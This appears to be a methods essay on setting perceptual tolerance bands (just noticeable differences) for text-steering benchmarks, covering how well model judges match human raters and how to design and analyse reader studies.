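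*Can GPT replace human raters?* (Mangiaterra, Al-Azary and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on harder material: 687 metaphors in English and Italian, such as "Sarcasm is a knife". The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for comprehensibility and, for familiarity, at 0.61 in English and 0.65 in Italian. The correlation was only 0.37 for how easily an English metaphor calls up a mental image. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings also predicted how quickly people could decide whether a metaphor made sense, almost as well as human ratings did. This is better evidence than another correlation between ratings, and the model can't have memorised the human ratings for those metaphors because they went online only after its training data ended.

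Model judges also ranked among the best automatic measures of readability that Belem and colleagues tested. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 ordered angry sentences much as people did. So it seems reasonable to let a model sort texts by tone or difficulty, at least when the differences are not too small.

### What a correlation leaves out

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) point out in *Machine individuality* that the usual correlation coefficient ignores differences of scale. Suppose people rate the warmth of five emails at 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 on average, and a model rates them at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is 1, although the gaps between the model's ratings are twice as large.

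Averages also hide the noise that determines the JND. If one person's impression of an email varies by 1 point, the JND is 0.95 points. If the model's ratings vary by only 0.3 points, its JND is 0.29 of its own points, or 0.14 points on the human scale. The model's threshold would be about a seventh of a person's, even though the correlation would still be 1.

Averaging can also make weak agreement look strong, as it did for the automatic measures of formality. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated 300 answers for qualities such as verbosity. The correlation between human and model ratings of single answers ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. It rose substantially when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models that wrote the answers.

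Some comparisons with human agreement also overstate how well the model does relative to people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two texts was more persuasive only 56% of the time, while a model agreed with the human majority 72% of the time. But a single person would also agree with the majority more often than with another person. If all the pairs were equally hard and all the judges equally reliable, 56% agreement between two people would mean that each chose the more popular text about 67% of the time. This would reduce the model's lead over one person from 16 points to 5.

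*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows the same problem with ratings of answers to cultural questions. Models agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.418 and 0.474. The models had seemed to agree better only because each was compared with the average of three people's ratings.

### Spacing that depends on the question

A language model can rank items in roughly the same order as a person but badly misjudge the size of the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model judge with one person on the readability of computer code before and after a model had tidied it. Their rankings correlated at 0.77, but the model judge's ratings showed an improvement 2.8 times as large as the person's did. The exact ratio is unreliable because the comparison used only one human rater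 and 20 pairs.

A broader comparison suggests that the mismatch varies by attribute. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) estimated the underlying quality of each text from a judge's scores. They measured the gap between the texts with the highest scores and those with the lowest, and divided the gap for each of seven models by the gap for people. The ratio, which is 1 when the gaps match, was between 0.99 and 1.46 for verbosity and between 1.71 and 3.19 for the naturalness of dialogue.

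A model can also space the same things differently when the format of the question changes. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate, from −50 to 50, how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12. The researchers simulated 30 participants for most models and fitted Stevens's power law to the ratings. In this law, an exponent below 1 means that doubling the money less than doubles the rating.

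When each amount came in a separate prompt, the exponents for the nine models trained to follow instructions ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. GPT-4o mini's were 0.03 or less, so on its fitted curve the rating for winning £12 is at most 13% higher than the rating for winning 20p.

Marks and Vollberg compare this with a standard human exponent of about 0.88, but that figure comes from people's choices between gambles, not from ratings of how they felt. In *Models of Affective Decision Making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) had 56 people rate their feelings about the same range of amounts. The exponents were 0.51 for feelings people expected and 0.43 for feelings they reported after the outcome. Human ratings are therefore also compressed, though less than the models' isolated ratings.

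| Judge and task | Exponent for gains | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|
| People, choosing between gambles | 0.88 | +84% |
| People, rating expected feelings | 0.51 | +42% |
| GPT-5 nano, one amount per prompt | 0.16 | +12% |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | +27% |
| GPT-5 nano, all amounts together | 0.98 | +97% |
| Kimi K2.5, one amount per prompt | 0.20 | +15% |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | +47% |
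| Kimi K2.5, all amounts together | 0.96 | +95% |

People in Charpentier and colleagues' study rated one amount after another and could remember their earlier answers, so the fairest comparison is with the models that were shown their earlier ratings. Those models' exponents are close to the human ones. But Marks and Vollberg tried this with only two models, and the simulated participants' curves varied widely, from almost straight lines to a sudden jump followed by a nearly flat stretch.

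In isolated ratings, eight of the nine models generally rated gains more intensely than losses of the same size, whereas people rated them about equally. For example, Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only halfway to the bottom.

These exponents are unsuitable for warmth because the models were reporting their own feelings about money, rather than predicting a reader's feelings about text. The effect of the format is more likely to carry over. A model may space its warmth ratings differently when it rates one email per prompt than when it sees ten at once.

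### Do models make the same mistakes?

A model's answers to a repeated question usually vary much less than different people's answers do, so counting its wrong answers over many runs on the same pair is a poor way to estimate the human error rate. In *CogGym* (2026), repeated runs of GPT-5.2 reproduced 72% of the variability among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus. Raising the randomness setting doesn't solve this, according to *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), because repeated runs vary around one fixed judgment, while people differ in how they interpret a sentence. If a model always gives the same answer to a pair, it is right either every time or never, so repeating the question can't produce a 75% point.

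A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its judgment is correct. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Gemma's average confidence when comparing search results was 0.979 for correct judgments and 0.964 for incorrect ones.

Using a panel of different models adds variety to the ratings, but the models may not disagree on the same items that people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 open models with eight people on 1,600 news summaries. It estimated each summary's quality and how much its ratings still varied after adjusting for strict and lenient raters. Between the seven largest models and the three human experts, the correlation was 0.69 for quality but only 0.09 for this remaining variation.

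In the full panels, models had more trouble with consistency (whether a summary matches its article). The spread of their ratings exceeded their overall median spread in 75% of cases, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, it did so in 35% of cases for models and 57% for people. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and scattered ratings are not the same as errors on close pairs, so stronger judges might do better at setting a JND. Still, Cong and colleagues found that agreement about quality gave almost no indication of which cases people found hard.

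*STATe-of-Thoughts*, however, offers some evidence that a model can stand in for human judges. Its model judge's performance relative to people was about the same whether it had rated the two texts in a pair as close together or far apart. That makes the judge useful for picking the more persuasive text, but it doesn't show that the judge's error rate falls, as people's does, when the texts are further apart.

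### JNDs for images

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured thresholds in 20 models that accept images. They blurred, brightened, compressed or otherwise altered pictures in 50 or 100 steps and looked for the weakest change that each model reported, counting it only if the model also reported the next two steps. Twelve people did a similar task. Lower numbers in the table mean finer perception.

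| Change | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| Contrast | 3.42 | 14.96 | 15.57 |
| Text watermark | 1.73 | 25.15 | 20.37 |
| JPEG compression | 52.68 | 41.28 | 44.38 |

People's average thresholds were lower than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model overall, by 26% for basic distortions, 89% for added masks and watermarks, and 41% for changes of viewpoint. However, both models in the table did better than people on JPEG compression.

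Part of the gap may come from the procedure. People looked for the weakest change that made the image flicker, and flicker makes small differences easier to notice. The models answered questions such as whether there was any noticeable difference in contrast, so their thresholds also depended on how likely they were to answer yes. For four models, naming the type of change in the question lowered the threshold for blur by an average of 38%. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may detect smaller changes.

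Images are only an analogy for text. The visual part of these models compresses an image before the language part receives it, and this compression can erase faint changes. Text reaches a model with every word and comma intact, so a model comparing two emails may make the opposite error and react to differences that readers never notice.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) is a little closer to text, because its models compared magnitudes without pictures. A Llama model had a Weber fraction in the human range, but a Mistral model did not. Both models represented times and distances on a logarithmic scale internally, yet they did no better than chance at comparing them. So a logarithmic internal scale doesn't guarantee that a model can tell two magnitudes apart.

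### Bias and individuality

If a judge rates every text one point too warm, an evaluator can subtract one point from each rating. The error also disappears when the judge compares two versions of the same email. Errors that depend on the particular words are harder to remove. Kriegmair and Wulff separated these two kinds of error in 74.9 million ratings that ten open models gave to more than 100,000 words, on 14 scales such as arousal, concreteness and humour. Each model rated every word five times on each scale, so they could also separate random variation between runs.

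Judgments that the models shared explained 32.1% of the variation. Each model's own stable reactions to particular words explained another 16.9%, and the remaining half was constant bias and random variation. The share from these individual reactions was only 4.8% for valence (how positive or negative a word is), but 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for associations with gender. Changing which model acts as judge would therefore probably matter less for rating positivity than for rating excitement, although ratings of single words may not predict ratings of whole texts.

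Averaging several models would cancel some of these individual reactions, but not the errors that the models share. Kriegmair and Wulff found that the models' ratings had average correlations of only 0.48 to 0.67 with people's ratings across the 14 scales. Even when the models on a panel agree closely, their ratings still need to be checked against people's.

### Calibrating a model against people

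Since models are better at ordering texts than at reproducing human errors, evaluators can divide the work:

1. People compare pairs from a sample of texts, and their answers fix the JND at several levels of the attribute.
2. The model scores the same texts, with one fixed prompt and format. The researchers work out how many of its points make one human JND at each level.
3. The model scores the rest of the benchmark, and the converted JND sets the tolerance band.
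4. New readers compare new pairs that the model places about one JND apart. If the conversion holds, they should be right about 75% of the time.

Suppose the sample gives a JND of 8 model points, but in the check people are right in only 66% of 400 judgments of pairs 8 points apart. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, or somewhat more if the same readers and texts recur, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the bell curve, 66% corresponds to 0.41 and 75% to 0.67, so the JND for the new texts is about

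8 × (0.67 ÷ 0.41) = 13 points

A band of 8 points would have penalised misses that readers could not reliably see. Testing people on pairs 40 points apart would not have revealed this, because they would have got nearly all of them right under either value.

Human answers can also correct a model's tallies, using the agreement rates described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose a model calls the rewritten email warmer than the original in 90% of pairs. In a sample with human answers, it agrees with people 95% of the time when they choose the rewrite, but only 30% of the time when they choose the original. If people choose the rewrite in a share p of all pairs, then

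0.95 × p + 0.70 × (1 − p) = 0.90

and p is 80%. The correction works only for pairs about as close as those in the sample, since agreement changes with the size of the difference. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a more general statistical model that learns such adjustments from a limited number of human labels.

The evaluators should repeat the check with new human pairs whenever they change the judge or its prompt. When Choi and colleagues added typos or line breaks to the judges' prompts, or replaced five words with synonyms, none of the seven models stayed within the researchers' limit for consistency on every criterion.

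## How could a perceptual study set the tolerance in a benchmark?

A model judge can apply a human threshold to thousands of texts, but the threshold has to be measured in people first. Nobody seems to have done this for a steering benchmark. But researchers in image compression and video streaming routinely measure such thresholds, and most of their methods would work for text.

### Choosing levels and writing pairs

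The JND may change with the reference level, so experimenters should measure it at several levels, such as grades 5, 8 and 11 for difficulty or 150, 450 and 1,350 words for length. At each level, they should test differences ranging from ones most readers will miss to ones nearly everyone will notice. If a pilot study suggests a JND of about one grade, differences of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 grades in each direction would cover that range.

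In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) prepared compressed images in a similar way. They compressed each of 70 pictures by seven methods and kept 20 versions per method, spaced about 0.2 JNDs apart. They chose the versions with an automatic measure of visible distortion, so the spacing is only an estimate until people judge the images. Caution is sensible because the 36 automatic measures they compared disagreed more as the levels got closer together. For text, researchers can choose the versions with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, then use readers' answers to check whether equal steps in grade were equally easy to notice.

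The two versions in a pair should have the same content and differ on one attribute. Other attributes will inevitably change too, so the experimenters should keep those changes small and measure them. They could have a model write dozens of rewrites of each text, then keep those at the right grade whose length and formality barely changed. An editor would check that no facts were lost. The experimenters should also record sentence length and word length separately.

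Suppose they prepare 20 source texts at each of the three levels, each with a reference version, five easier versions and five harder ones. Pairing each reference with its ten alternatives gives 600 pairs. If ten readers judge each pair, that makes 6,000 answers. With 150-word passages, 200 readers could do this by judging 30 pairs each, which takes about 38 minutes of reading, and nobody would have to see the same source text twice.

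### What to ask the readers

Each reader sees two versions side by side, in random positions, and says which is harder to read. Being forced to choose can be tiring when the versions are nearly identical. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) reports that a "Not sure" button reduces the mental load without distorting the psychometric function. The simplest scoring method counts each "Not sure" as half a correct answer, the average score for a guess. If 260 answers are right, 60 are wrong and 80 are "Not sure", the score is (260 + 40) ÷ 400, or 75%.

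Image researchers can also make people more sensitive to differences. In the boosted comparisons of the JPEG AIC-3 standard, viewers see enlarged images with exaggerated flaws, each flickering against the original ten times a second. The standard also includes plain comparisons, and *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024) treats the scale from plain comparisons as the one researchers ultimately need to estimate. Highlighting every changed word in a text would similarly make differences easier to notice. It might help experimenters rank very close versions, but the tolerance band should come from unmarked text, because that is what users read.

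In a separate session, readers see a request, the original and one rewrite, and say whether they would ask for a change. Their answers give the acceptability threshold. Some of the rewrites should be exactly on target, because some people will object to anything. If 15% object to perfect rewrites and 50% object to rewrites that miss by two grades, the miss has put off

(50 − 15) ÷ (100 − 15) = 41%

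of the readers who would otherwise have been satisfied, so the threshold for half of them is a little above two grades.

### From answers to a threshold

The 6,000 answers cover five sizes of difference at three levels, which makes 400 for each combination. If 75% of 400 independent answers are correct, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 400) = 0.022

and the 95% interval is about plus or minus four percentage points. For the reader with a noise of 1.2 grades, whose JND is 1.1 grades, four points on the curve correspond to about 0.2 grades. Fitting one curve through all 2,000 answers at a level would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.1 grades.

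The answers are not really independent, however. Each group of 400 comes from only 20 source texts, and answers about the same text tend to resemble one another. If they correlate at 0.1, the 400 answers carry as much information as

400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 138

independent ones, and the interval widens to plus or minus seven points. With 80 texts and five answers about each, it would be plus or minus five. Adding texts therefore helps more than adding readers for the same texts.

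Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions*, warn that an ordinary regression on pooled answers gives invalid standard errors, because it treats variation within a person like variation between people. A mixed model keeps them apart. *Speed Overestimation of the Moving Away Object*, a study of perceived motion, uses one for paired comparisons that gives each participant a bias and a sensitivity of their own. Adding a term for the text gives

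z(chance of calling the right-hand text harder) = a + u + (b + v + w) × d

where d is how many grades harder the right-hand text is, and is negative if that text is easier. The average bias towards the right-hand side is a, and u is how far this reader departs from it. The average sensitivity is b, and v and w are the departures of this reader and this text. For a typical reader and text,

JND = 0.674 ÷ b

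If the sensitivity b is 0.59 per grade, the JND is 1.1 grades. A reader whose b is 0.2 higher has a JND of 0.85 grades, and one whose b is 0.2 lower has a JND of 1.7 grades.

The analysis needs a separate term for the text because the same measured change can be obvious in one article and hard to notice in another. In Diallo and colleagues' steering experiment, the spread of the ratings suggested that comprehensibility depended on the prompt as well as the steering strength.

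With the Bayesian version of the model, researchers can also reuse earlier data at a reduced weight. If they have 2,000 answers about news stories and now want a threshold for legal letters, they can give the old answers a weight of 0.25, so they count for about as much as 500 new ones. Mezzetti and colleagues suggest lowering the weight when old and new data disagree, and repeating the analysis with several weights to see how much the result depends on the weight.

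A JND is hard to reuse without its uncertainty and the conditions under which it was measured. A study could report, for example, "1.1 grades at grade 8, 95% interval 0.9 to 1.4, 75% correct, 150-word news passages side by side, adult native speakers".

### Whose threshold?

Readers differ, and a band set at the median JND will tolerate some misses that half of them can reliably notice. Video researchers use a stricter convention, the satisfied user ratio, which is the share of viewers who notice no difference from the original. The 75% point, as *SUR-FeatNet* (2020) defines it, is the strongest distortion at which at least 75% of viewers still notice nothing. (This 75% is a share of people, whereas the 75% in the definition of the JND is a share of answers.)

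Suppose eight readers have JNDs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6 grades. The median is 1.1 grades, but a band of 0.9 would stay within the JND of six of the eight, which meets the 75% convention. The median is a reasonable choice for comparing models, since it describes a typical reader. A company choosing defaults for everyone, or for professional editors, has more reason to protect sensitive readers with a narrower band.

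Identifying the sensitive readers takes more data than estimating the median. After 30 answers, the 95% interval for a reader with a true JND of 1.1 grades would run from about 0.7 to 2.9. The mixed model can estimate how much readers vary even when it can't estimate each reader's JND precisely, but it usually assumes that their sensitivities follow a bell curve. Zhu, Le Callet and colleagues (2022) reject a similar assumption about viewers' thresholds as inaccurate in *On the benefit of parameter-driven approaches for the modeling and the prediction*. A smaller panel whose members each judge several hundred pairs would show how sensitivities are actually spread.

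### Scoring only what falls outside the band

Once the band is known, the score can ignore misses inside it:

banded error = size of the miss − band, or 0 if the miss is smaller than the band

Suppose model A misses each of ten requests by 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale, while model B hits eight exactly and misses two by 0.50. Both have a mean error of 0.10. With a band of 0.12, A's mean banded error is 0 because all its misses fall within the band. B's two misses each exceed the band by 0.38, so its mean banded error is 2 × 0.38 ÷ 10, or 0.076.

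| Band | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 0.08 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 0.076 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.070 |

A ranks above B for any band between 0 and 0.50, so uncertainty in the JND would not change the ranking here. When the ranking does change within the JND's 95% interval, the benchmark should report that it can't separate the models. Hard limits can reverse the ranking. If each miss puts the text over a strict character limit, B succeeds eight times out of ten and A never does.

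Counting only the part of a miss that falls outside the band also avoids a jump in the score at the band's edge. If the whole miss counted once it left the band, a miss of 0.119 would score 0 and a miss of 0.121 would score 0.121. Chang and colleagues' binned scores have similar jumps at their cut points.

If a user asks for a change smaller than the band, such as 0.10 when the band is 0.12, a model can get a perfect score by returning the text unchanged. The benchmark should ask for changes at least two or three times the width of the band, or check separately that readers can tell the output from the original. If the requested change is twice the band, an unchanged text misses the target by one full band more than the tolerance allows.

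A threshold study is more useful for deciding where the penalty should start than how fast it should grow. Jenadeleh and colleagues point out that a curve fitted to people's thresholds can't reliably predict perceived quality above or below the threshold. To learn how much the larger misses bother readers, a study would also need to have people compare those misses with each other.

### Combining several attributes

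A miss of one grade and a miss of 100 words have no common unit, but dividing each miss by its JND gives them one:

total miss = √((difficulty miss ÷ difficulty JND)² + (length miss ÷ length JND)² + …)

The news article that should have come back at grade 8 and 600 words came back at grade 6.5 and 450 words. On Chang and colleagues' scale, the difficulty miss is larger, at 0.15 against 0.10 for length. In JNDs, the length miss is larger. With a difficulty JND of 1.1 grades, the text is 1.4 JNDs too easy, and with a length JND of 15%, measured on a log scale, it is 2.1 JNDs too short. The total miss is 2.5 JNDs. Both JNDs are assumptions, but any real pair would also change the relative weights of difficulty and length.

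After this scaling, the band is one JND wide on every axis. It can apply to each attribute separately or to the total, and the choice matters when there are many small misses. A text that is 0.9 JNDs off on each of four attributes passes four separate tests, but its total miss is 1.8 JNDs. A reader comparing it with a perfect version on one attribute would be right 73% of the time. With all four attributes at once, the reader would be right 89% of the time, if the noise in the four impressions were independent.

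That condition often fails, because the attributes overlap. Longer words raise the difficulty score and may also make a text feel more formal, so the formula can count one change twice. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in a reader's two impressions, and x and y are the two misses in JNDs, the corrected distance is

√((x² − 2ρxy + y²) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

Suppose ρ is 0.6. A text that is two JNDs too hard and two JNDs too formal has a corrected distance of 2.2. If the text is equally hard but two JNDs too informal, the corrected distance is 4.5, because that combination is unusual and easier to notice. The uncorrected formula gives 2.8 for both.

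Benchmark designers can't take ρ from a collection of texts, because it describes readers' impressions. Correlations between attributes depend on what is being correlated. In Chang and colleagues' data, several attributes rose and fell together in the source texts, but many of those correlations changed sign in a small model's rewrites once the analysis controlled for the source text and the instruction. To estimate ρ, experimenters could have the same readers judge both attributes on the same pairs, then test the formula on new pairs that differ on both. Until then, separate scores for each attribute are safer than a total.

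### Testing the claim that a model is on target

Developers who want to say that a model hits its targets on average can't rely on a test that finds no significant difference between the outputs and the target, because the study may have been too small to detect one. *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score and Just Noticeable Difference?* (Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a test can miss a difference. Twenty viewers compared original videos with versions at the 75% point, where a quarter of people should notice a difference, and rated how visible it was. The average rating of 4.79 out of 5 was close to the 4.75 that would result if three quarters of viewers gave a 5 and the rest a 4. Yet the ratings differed significantly from those of the originals for only 11% of the videos.

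Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. In the version that Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains for psychologists, researchers first state the largest difference they would consider negligible. They then test whether they can reject the possibility that the true difference is that large in either direction:

lower test: t = (average miss + band) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of texts)

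upper test: t = (average miss − band) ÷ (standard deviation ÷ √number of texts)

If the first value is high enough and the second low enough, the average is within the band. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the band.

Suppose the target is grade 8 and the band is 1.1 grades. A model's outputs average 0.4 grades too hard, with a standard deviation of 2 grades.

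| Number of texts | 90% interval for the average miss | Significantly off target? | Average shown to be within the band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.51 to 1.31 | No | No |
| 50 | −0.07 to 0.87 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.24 to 0.56 | Yes | Yes |

Fifteen texts are too few to tell whether the model's writing is too difficult to read, but 400 are enough to show that it is slightly too difficult and that the average error is too small for the typical reader to notice.

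The average can still be misleading, because if this model's errors follow a bell curve, only 41% of its individual outputs are within 1.1 grades of the target. It is therefore more useful to report the share of outputs inside the band. If 180 of 200 outputs are inside, the share is 90% and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 86.5%, which supports a claim that at least 80% are on target.

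An equivalence test is useful only if its bounds are well chosen. When researchers have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a bound, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. With 100 people in each of two groups, that is 0.41 standard deviations. In a benchmark, this would make the definition of "on target" depend on the developer's budget. A measured JND avoids this problem. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a similar approach in medicine, where a bound of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale was set at the point where patients with back pain say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". Since the JND is an estimate, a cautious developer would use the lower end of its interval as the bound.

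### Using the variation between human texts

Human writing varies even when nobody is trying to change it, and a benchmark could use that variation as its yardstick without recruiting any readers. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of human texts to continue. They scored the results on established dimensions of style, six for English and eight for Czech, such as how narrative a text is. For each dimension, they calculated

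score = average difference between the human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the differences between the two parts of the human texts

They then combined the dimensions into one distance, as in the formula for steering error. The two parts of a human text can differ substantially. On the dimension that runs from conversational to informational writing, the second parts of the English texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first parts. A model should not lose marks for drifting about as much as human authors do.

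In English, the base version of Llama 3.1, which was not trained to follow instructions, differed from the human continuations about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. In Czech, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, a score that hardly any model exceeded in English.

Before the score could set a tolerance band, it would have to divide a model's stylistic drift by the standard deviation instead of the standard error. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same drift gets a higher score in a larger collection. If the differences between the parts have a standard deviation of 5 points and a model drifts by 2, its score is 4 with 100 texts and 8 with 400. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 0.4 in both cases.

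Even then, natural variation doesn't measure what readers can notice. Two parts of an article might differ by 1.5 grades, which is noticeable if readers can detect a difference of 1.1, or by only 0.5, which they can't detect. Natural variation suits requests such as "continue this in my style", where the writer's own range is the target. It suits "make this one grade easier" less well, because the user has asked for a particular change.

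### Borrowing thresholds from human preferences

Machine translation researchers had a similar problem. A new system might beat an old one by one point on an automatic score, but nobody knew whether people would see an improvement. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, studied this using 6,530 pairs of translation systems that people had already evaluated. For each size of gap in an automatic score, they took the 300 pairs whose gaps were closest to that size and counted how often human judges preferred the system with the better score. They then fitted a smooth curve and used it to find the gap needed for each level of agreement.

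| Agreement with people | BLEU | ChrF | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| 90% | never | 3.05 | 0.85 |

BLEU and ChrF count the word or character sequences that a translation shares with a human one, while CometKiwi is a trained model that needs no human translation. Equally informative gaps therefore differ in size between metrics, and a gap of 0.42 on CometKiwi is as informative as one of 1.79 on BLEU. The required gap stays the same as the test set grows, even though smaller gaps become statistically significant.

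A steering benchmark could do the same with existing comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Researchers would use a classifier to score every answer for warmth, group the pairs by the gap in their scores, and find the gap at which people call the higher-scoring answer warmer 75% of the time. This only works if people judged which answer was warmer, but most preference data records which answer they liked better.

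This figure is not a JND, because disagreement can come from noise in the readers' judgments or from errors in the metric. BLEU never reaches 90% agreement, however large the gap, because it often measures the wrong things. Kocmi and colleagues' judgments also compare whole systems, averaged over many sentences, and an average gap can be clear even when the difference between two individual translations is not.

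Their results also show that such a threshold depends on how closely related the compared systems are. A two-point BLEU gap matched people's preference about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% when the systems were unrelated. Rewrites of a single source text are more like the related systems, so a warmth threshold taken from unrelated chatbot answers would probably be too large for them. Kocmi and colleagues lacked the data to test whether a one-point difference means the same at different starting scores. A study with several reference levels can test this directly.

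Mapping score gaps is an easy way to get a provisional tolerance band, especially for an attribute that only a classifier can measure. A small forced-choice study on same-content pairs can then correct the band.

### When the user sees only one text

The main objection to this approach is that a threshold from direct comparisons is probably too strict, because users rarely see two versions side by side. They get one output and decide whether it is good enough. Image researchers recognise the same problem. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) quotes a conclusion that flicker tests suit conservative checks, because they reveal even differences that viewers would not notice without a reference.

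The objection is sound, but it matters less when users have an earlier version to compare, as they do when they ask for a rewrite or a second draft. Readers who can't tell two versions apart side by side are also very unlikely to do so when they see only one. A tolerance band based on side-by-side comparisons will therefore penalise some misses that users would never notice, but it will rarely allow one that they would.

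How much wider the band should be depends partly on memory. Suppose a reader's impression of each text has a noise of 1.2 grades, and remembering the earlier text adds an independent noise of 1.5. The JND then rises from 1.1 to

0.674 × √(1.2² + 1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.5 grades

The real figure for memory noise is unknown. After hearing another 80 syllables, listeners recognise changes in a sentence's syntax at close to chance, though they still notice changes in meaning. In *Video, text, and memory*, memory for a text's wording fell only slightly over a week, partly because it was already poor soon after reading. But *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading* (2020) argues that readers may keep more of the exact words than they realise, and that earlier memory tests were not sensitive enough to show it. Memory for tone may differ from memory for wording, since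 a reader can forget every phrase of an email and still remember that it was cold.

A delayed test would measure the effect. Readers would see one version, spend three minutes on an unrelated task, read the other version and say which was harder to read. Some should get the same version twice, to show how much easier a text seems on a second reading. Repeating the test with no delay and with a delay of a day would show how fast the JND grows as the delay lengthens.

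A single-text test comes closer to ordinary use. Each reader sees a request and one output, and says whether the output is what the user asked for. Half the readers get a version on target and half get one that misses by a known amount. Because some people complain more readily than others, the analysis uses d′, as in the experiments on grammatical sentences. Suppose 55% of readers reject a version that is two grades too hard and 25% reject the version on target:

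d′ = z(0.55) − z(0.25) = 0.13 + 0.67 = 0.80

One JND corresponds to a d′ of 0.95. If d′ grows in proportion to the miss, it takes a miss of

2 × (0.95 ÷ 0.80) = 2.4 grades

to reach that level, about twice the side-by-side JND. Part of the increase comes from readers' different ideas of what the request meant, which is appropriate, because real users differ in the same way.

With both thresholds, a benchmark could sort misses by who would notice them. In this example, most readers would not notice a miss under 1.1 grades even in a direct comparison. A miss between 1.1 and 2.4 grades would matter to a user who compares drafts, and readers would notice a larger one even without a comparison. The 1.1-grade tolerance suits rewriting tasks, where the original is on the screen, and the 2.4-grade tolerance suits text that the model writes from scratch.
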